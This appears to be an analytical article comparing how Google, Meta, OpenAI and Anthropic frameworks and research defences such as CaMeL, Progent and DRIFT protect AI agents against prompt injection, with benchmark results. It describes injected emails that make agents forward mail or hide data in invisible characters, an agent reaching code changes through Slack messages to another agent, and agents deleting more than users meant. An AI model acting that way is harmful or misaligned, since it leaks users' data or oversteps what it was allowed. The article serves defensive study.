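In its response, Anthropic pointed out that NIST's definition of a security incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" leaves a gap, because an agent can do harm while using only the permissions it has. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means only the emails that person sent in the past month, but the agent deletes all of the past month's emails and everything from that person. There is no attacker, and nothing malfunctions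 in the usual sense.

### The principles of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI organises its guide around five principles:

- **Treat agents as identifiable actors.** A company should distinguish the responsible user or organisation from the agent, the running program and the task.
- **Constrain authority to the task at hand.** Controls should become stronger as the potential impact grows.
- **Assume that context is untrusted.** Retrieved text and tool responses must not be able to authorise a consequential action on their own.
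- **Enforce boundaries and observe actions.** Controls have to keep working when the agent is mistaken or misaligned.
- **Deploy with a plan.** The plan should take account of where the agent runs and what it can access.

Google's three principles also cover identity, limited authority and observation. Google describes the danger of untrusted context but has no principle about it or about deployment. Google includes human approval in its principle about human controllers, while OpenAI treats it as one way of limiting authority.

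Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) also has five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with human values and expectations, privacy, and secure interactions. Anthropic called it an early framework and expected to revise it. The framework gives privacy more prominence than Google's or OpenAI's principles do. For example, an agent might learn of a confidential decision while helping one department and mention it to another.

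The alignment principle addresses harm that an agent can cause without an attacker. For example, an agent asked to organise a user's files might delete files it assumes are duplicates and rearrange every folder. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how the company applies these principles in its products.

OWASP's list and NIST's summary do not propose a design, so the table leaves them out.

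| | Google | Meta | OpenAI | Design patterns | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the agent** | Defined human users, whose instructions the system must tell from other input | The user; no detail on identity | A user or organisation, recorded separately from the agent and task | The user, who in some cases may be the attacker | The user, within limits an administrator can set |
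| **How powers are limited** | Permissions that change with the task; a policy engine | At most two of three risky properties per session | Credentials for one task; limits at the affected system | A structure that stops untrusted text from triggering actions | A setting for each action: allow, ask or block |
| **What people can observe** | Inputs, tool calls, outputs and ideally reasoning | Not covered | A record linking person, agent, task, action and effect | The plan or program, if the pattern uses one | Planned steps, shown to the user |
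| **Role of models in enforcement** | A second layer, inadequate alone for critical actions | None required; oversight agents are a research aim | Advice, and authorisation within fixed limits | None in the guarantees | Training and classifiers, alongside other controls |
| **Human approval** | For critical or irreversible actions | When all three properties are present, unless another reliable check exists | Before consequential actions or a wider scope | Good practice for every agent | For single actions or a whole plan |
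| **Evaluation offered** | None | None; invented examples | None | Ten case studies, argued in words | None of the framework as a whole; some usage data |

### One malicious email, four designs

In the running example, the user wants a summary of project emails sent to their manager. In an email, a stranger tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. Suppose the model follows the stranger's instruction.

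Under Google's design, the policy engine checks the request to forward the message. Google's example rule covers only sources already known to be suspicious, so this comparison assumes that the company using the agent has extended it to all outside mail. The engine then prompts the user for approval before any message leaves the company, and the attack fails if the user refuses. The summary reaches the manager without a prompt, but the user will see the same prompt whenever the agent tries to write to a client after reading outside mail.

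A developer following Meta's rule could let the agent send mail only to a list of trusted recipients. The stranger is not on the list, so the agent would not send the message, and the user would have to check only drafts addressed to someone new. The developer could instead limit whose mail the agent reads. The injection would then never reach the model, but the summary would omit anything from a new supplier.

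Under OpenAI's guide, the mail service itself rejects the message, because the task's credential covers only messages to the manager. If the user then wants to copy in a colleague, the agent has to stop and request a new grant. Much of the burden falls on the company, which needs a mail service that can enforce such narrow permissions.

A fixed plan stops the attack earliest. Before reading any mail, the assistant commits to searching for the project emails, summarising them and writing to the manager, so it cannot later forward a message to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this makes an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the content of messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. Some requests still need a flexible plan. For example, to tell a user's regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must first find out who they are and how many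 there are. A fixed plan also prevents the assistant from responding to what it finds, such as an urgent question in one of the emails.

In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's deputy head of security, Clinton (2026), suggests a simpler default in which an email agent that also reads web search results only creates drafts, and a person sends them. Clinton calls a list of allowed network destinations the strongest control against prompt injection. Such a list would not stop this attack by itself, because the agent's request goes to the company's own mail service, which is an allowed destination, and the mail service delivers the message to the stranger.

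All these designs leave the wording of the summary open to influence, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related attack that is even harder to catch. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email from the attacker. Hidden instructions in the email make the assistant look up sensitive information and write it into the reply in invisible characters. Sending the reply follows the plan, the attacker is the correct recipient, and even a user who reads the draft carefully sees nothing wrong. A company could program its mail tool to strip such characters, but only if it anticipates the attack.

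### Criticisms of Google's paper

Willison's objections to Google's paper include its question about separating trusted from untrusted input and the difficulty of adjusting permissions to each task. OpenAI's guide avoids the first problem by telling companies to assume that context is untrusted, so the model doesn't have to separate the two. Progent and Conseca partly address the second problem, since both write their initial policy before any model has read untrusted text.

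Willison's broadest objection is to Google's second layer, because he has trouble seeing why defences that offer no guarantee are worth adding to a security strategy. He also finds Google's paper less firm than the design-patterns paper, which requires that untrusted input cannot trigger consequential actions.

OpenAI's rule that advisory checks must never be the only protection against certain effects is partly consistent with his view. Aljumaily and colleagues' measurements support both sides. Spotlighting and a detector stopped most of the single attacks that got past fixed permissions, but made no difference against a fully compromised model. The second layer therefore helps against ordinary attacks, but a company should not count on it when estimating the worst case.

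Shostack + Friends' *Google's approach to AI Agents*, a post on a security consultancy's blog, jokes that the principle "agent powers must have limitations" is obvious, but says it was worth stating because the Model Context Protocol had left authentication and authorisation largely to individual developers, many of whom will do it badly. The post recommends Google's paper as a template for threat models, to which developers can add threats specific to their product.

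Its main complaint is that Google does not make clear who has to do what. Google's paragraph on testing mixes work for Google's customers with Google's own programme for paying outside researchers. OpenAI's guide addresses this directly by dividing responsibility according to who runs the agent:

- If the company runs the agent, it manages the running program, the credentials and the access controls. The model provider runs the model and processes the data sent to it.
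- If a provider runs the agent, the provider secures the service and keeps each customer separate from the others. The company still decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve.
- If the two run different parts, each is responsible for its own. A connector on the company's network remains the company's responsibility even when a remote agent calls it.

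For a hosted email agent, the provider would have to keep each customer's mail separate, and the company would have to limit the summary task to the manager. OpenAI sells agents, so it has an interest in how these responsibilities are divided, but the division is still more useful to a buyer than Google's paragraph.

Shostack + Friends also object to the word "alignment". Google's paper uses it to mean that an agent's actions reasonably match what the user intends. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind has used it for human values and societal goals, and has defined misalignment in terms of the developer's intent. These meanings can conflict when a travel company uses Google's model to sell a ticket, because the seller may want the customer to pay more.

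Later documents have not settled whose interests come first. OpenAI's guide provides for a record of whom an agent acts for, which helps after a dispute but does not rank the parties' interests. Anthropic's principle about "human values and expectations" also leaves the question open.

### Whether general-purpose agents can be secured

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees and advise developers to build narrower ones. Google and OpenAI expect companies to use general-purpose agents and try to limit the damage those agents can do. Clinton argues that when companies refuse to approve agents, employees connect their own, with no monitoring and no way to shut them off.

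The two sides mean different things by "secure". One wants a guarantee that holds against every injection within the threat model, while Clinton asks only that a company understand the remaining risk and accept it deliberately. Both can be right about the same agent. A bank might reject a 1% chance that an injection makes its agent move money, but accept a 1% chance that one spoils a draft the agent is writing.

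Clinton describes an agent that illustrates both positions. The agent, which helps Anthropic respond to security incidents, could read production logs, send Slack messages and write new documents, but could not edit or delete anything. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person arrived. It then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, to fix the fault.

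Without anyone planning it, permission to send messages had become an indirect way to propose changes to the company's software. Anthropic gave NIST a similar hypothetical example, in which an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A company that lists an agent's powers tool by tool can easily miss such routes, which supports the doubts about general-purpose agents.

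But the limits still worked, because a person reviewed the code before it was used. Clinton concludes that companies should set limits that don't depend on what they think the current model can't do.

Clinton also classified this agent as reading no untrusted content, because its logs and Slack messages came from inside the company. But logs often record text that outsiders supply, such as the web addresses they request. A company copying this design should check what its own logs contain before making the same assumption.

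### Whether a model may replace human approval

Google requires explicit human confirmation for critical or irreversible actions. Meta's rule allows human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta prefers people and conventional software for now, but is researching whether oversight agents could take over some checks. OpenAI already lets guardian agents authorise requests, provided that fixed controls protect against anything that must never happen automatically.

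Anthropic has moved furthest from human approval of each action, by letting a classifier replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts. It had told NIST in March 2026 that if a person must approve every action, much of the benefit of an agent disappears and the person "might as well do the task directly".

Its test of human reviewers supports the change for routine commands, since the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous ones than people did. The result is weaker evidence for large payments, because they are rare enough for a reviewer to stay alert and the reviewer may know whether the company owes the money.

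An agent can also decide when to ask the user. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This should help with misunderstandings, such as the ambiguous request to delete emails. It offers little protection against injection, because a model that has accepted an injected instruction as legitimate is unlikely to ask before following it.

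### Limits on the session, the task or the data

The frameworks apply their limits to different things. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a prompt injection and then, in the same conversation, to email the quarterly figures to an accountant.

Meta's limit applies to the whole session, so the agent, having already read an untrustworthy page, cannot both handle private figures and send email without supervision. The user must approve the email or start again with an empty context.

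OpenAI's limit applies to the task. The second request creates a new task with its own credential, which might allow one message to the accountant. But the page is still in the model's context, so the injection might add false bank details to the message, though it cannot change the recipient. OpenAI lists harmful influence that persists across tasks as a failure to test for, and wants companies to isolate and review any context that persists.

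Information-flow control attaches the limit to the data. In a system like FIDES, the second request goes ahead as usual unless the planner has read the page's text. If it has, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the software may block the message or ask the user. This is more precise than a limit on the session, but someone has to label the data correctly.

Google's design can express more than one of these limits, because permissions change with the task and a rule can depend on what the agent has read. Google does not say which limit to prefer. A company could combine Meta's approach with OpenAI's by starting a fresh session for every task, so that the model never has access to a new credential while an old web page is still in its context. The agent would then lose useful details between requests.

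### AgentDyn's retest of Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT

A framework can sound reasonable and still produce an agent that gets little done. Li and colleagues tested several defences for this problem on AgentDyn, whose 60 tasks all require the agent to change its plan. The benchmark covers shopping, work on GitHub and everyday chores, and has 560 task-attack pairs.

AgentDyn tested DRIFT as well as Progent and CaMeL. DRIFT makes an initial plan and uses it to set limits on tool calls and data. A validator can permit departures from the plan during the task. AgentDyn and DRIFT share three authors.

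The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with no attack, and the share of attacks that succeeded. Tool Filter lets the model choose at the start which tools it will need, then disables the rest. PIGuard is a guard model.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks | GPT-4o: attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks | Claude Sonnet 3.5: tasks | Claude Sonnet 3.5: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
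| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 16.9% | 58.3% | 3.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

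With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks, compared with 18 for DRIFT, 4 for Progent and none for CaMeL. Progent's mistakes in assigning permissions accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT could adapt better but still depended on its first plan. PIGuard often mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

DRIFT completed more tasks than Progent with all three models. It let through fewer attacks than Progent with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more with Claude Sonnet 3.5.

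Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection, kept far more of its usefulness than these systems did. It completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may be the more practical defence. However, the 9% figure comes from a fixed attack, and Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded against the same family of models 96% of the time.

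AgentDyn is better evidence about usefulness than about security. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They emphasised older models because developers had probably trained newer ones on the same attack template.

The agents were also told to complete tasks "without requesting user confirmation", because they otherwise kept stopping to ask. The scores therefore measure how the defences perform without the human help that Google, Meta and OpenAI all rely on for difficult cases.

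CaMeL's score of zero needs careful interpretation. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each setting. They also classified the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open; 12 leave the actions open, 30 leave only some details open, and 18 are fully specified. CaMeL failed even the fully specified tasks, so vague requests cannot be the whole explanation. Some failures may be due to steps that appear only during the task, such as logging in, and others to unsuitable policies.

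### Why the published scores do not make a ranking

Narisetty and colleagues put the results of several defences in one table and warn that the figures are not on a common scale. The table gives the share of tasks completed for CaMeL, the fall in successful attacks for Progent, and the loss of usefulness for RTBAS. It gives no headline figure for FIDES.

Even figures in the same unit can measure different things. Comparing CaMeL on o3 with Progent on GPT-4o would partly compare the models. Progent and FIDES also exclude different attacks from their AgentDojo counts. On Agent Security Bench, another benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, a larger drop than on AgentDojo but to a higher final rate.

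The benchmarks also differ in where attackers can place injections. In one AgentDojo task, the injection sits in the main text of a website owned by a friendly character called Dora. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a stranger could not normally write there, and a defence cannot tell whether Dora wrote the instruction. On a similar page in AgentDyn, the attacker can write only in an advertisement. A defence that considers where text appears could therefore do well on AgentDyn but gain nothing from this on AgentDojo.

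A ranking by score would also leave out how much work each system takes to install. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. A company with dozens of working agents might reasonably decide either way on a system that scores slightly better at stopping attacks but takes a year to install.

Anthropic says no rigorous standard exists for comparing how well agent systems resist prompt injection. Companies use their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Anthropic thinks NIST and similar bodies are well placed to maintain shared benchmarks.

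Narisetty and colleagues have proposed a protocol for testing defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker would know the policy and adapt to it, try to disguise where data came from, and try to trick users into endorsing malicious content. For every defence, testers would report the attack success rate, how useful the agent remains, how often the defence asks the user, and its running cost. So far they have run a small part of the protocol, on one defence, with one small model and one handwritten adaptive attack.
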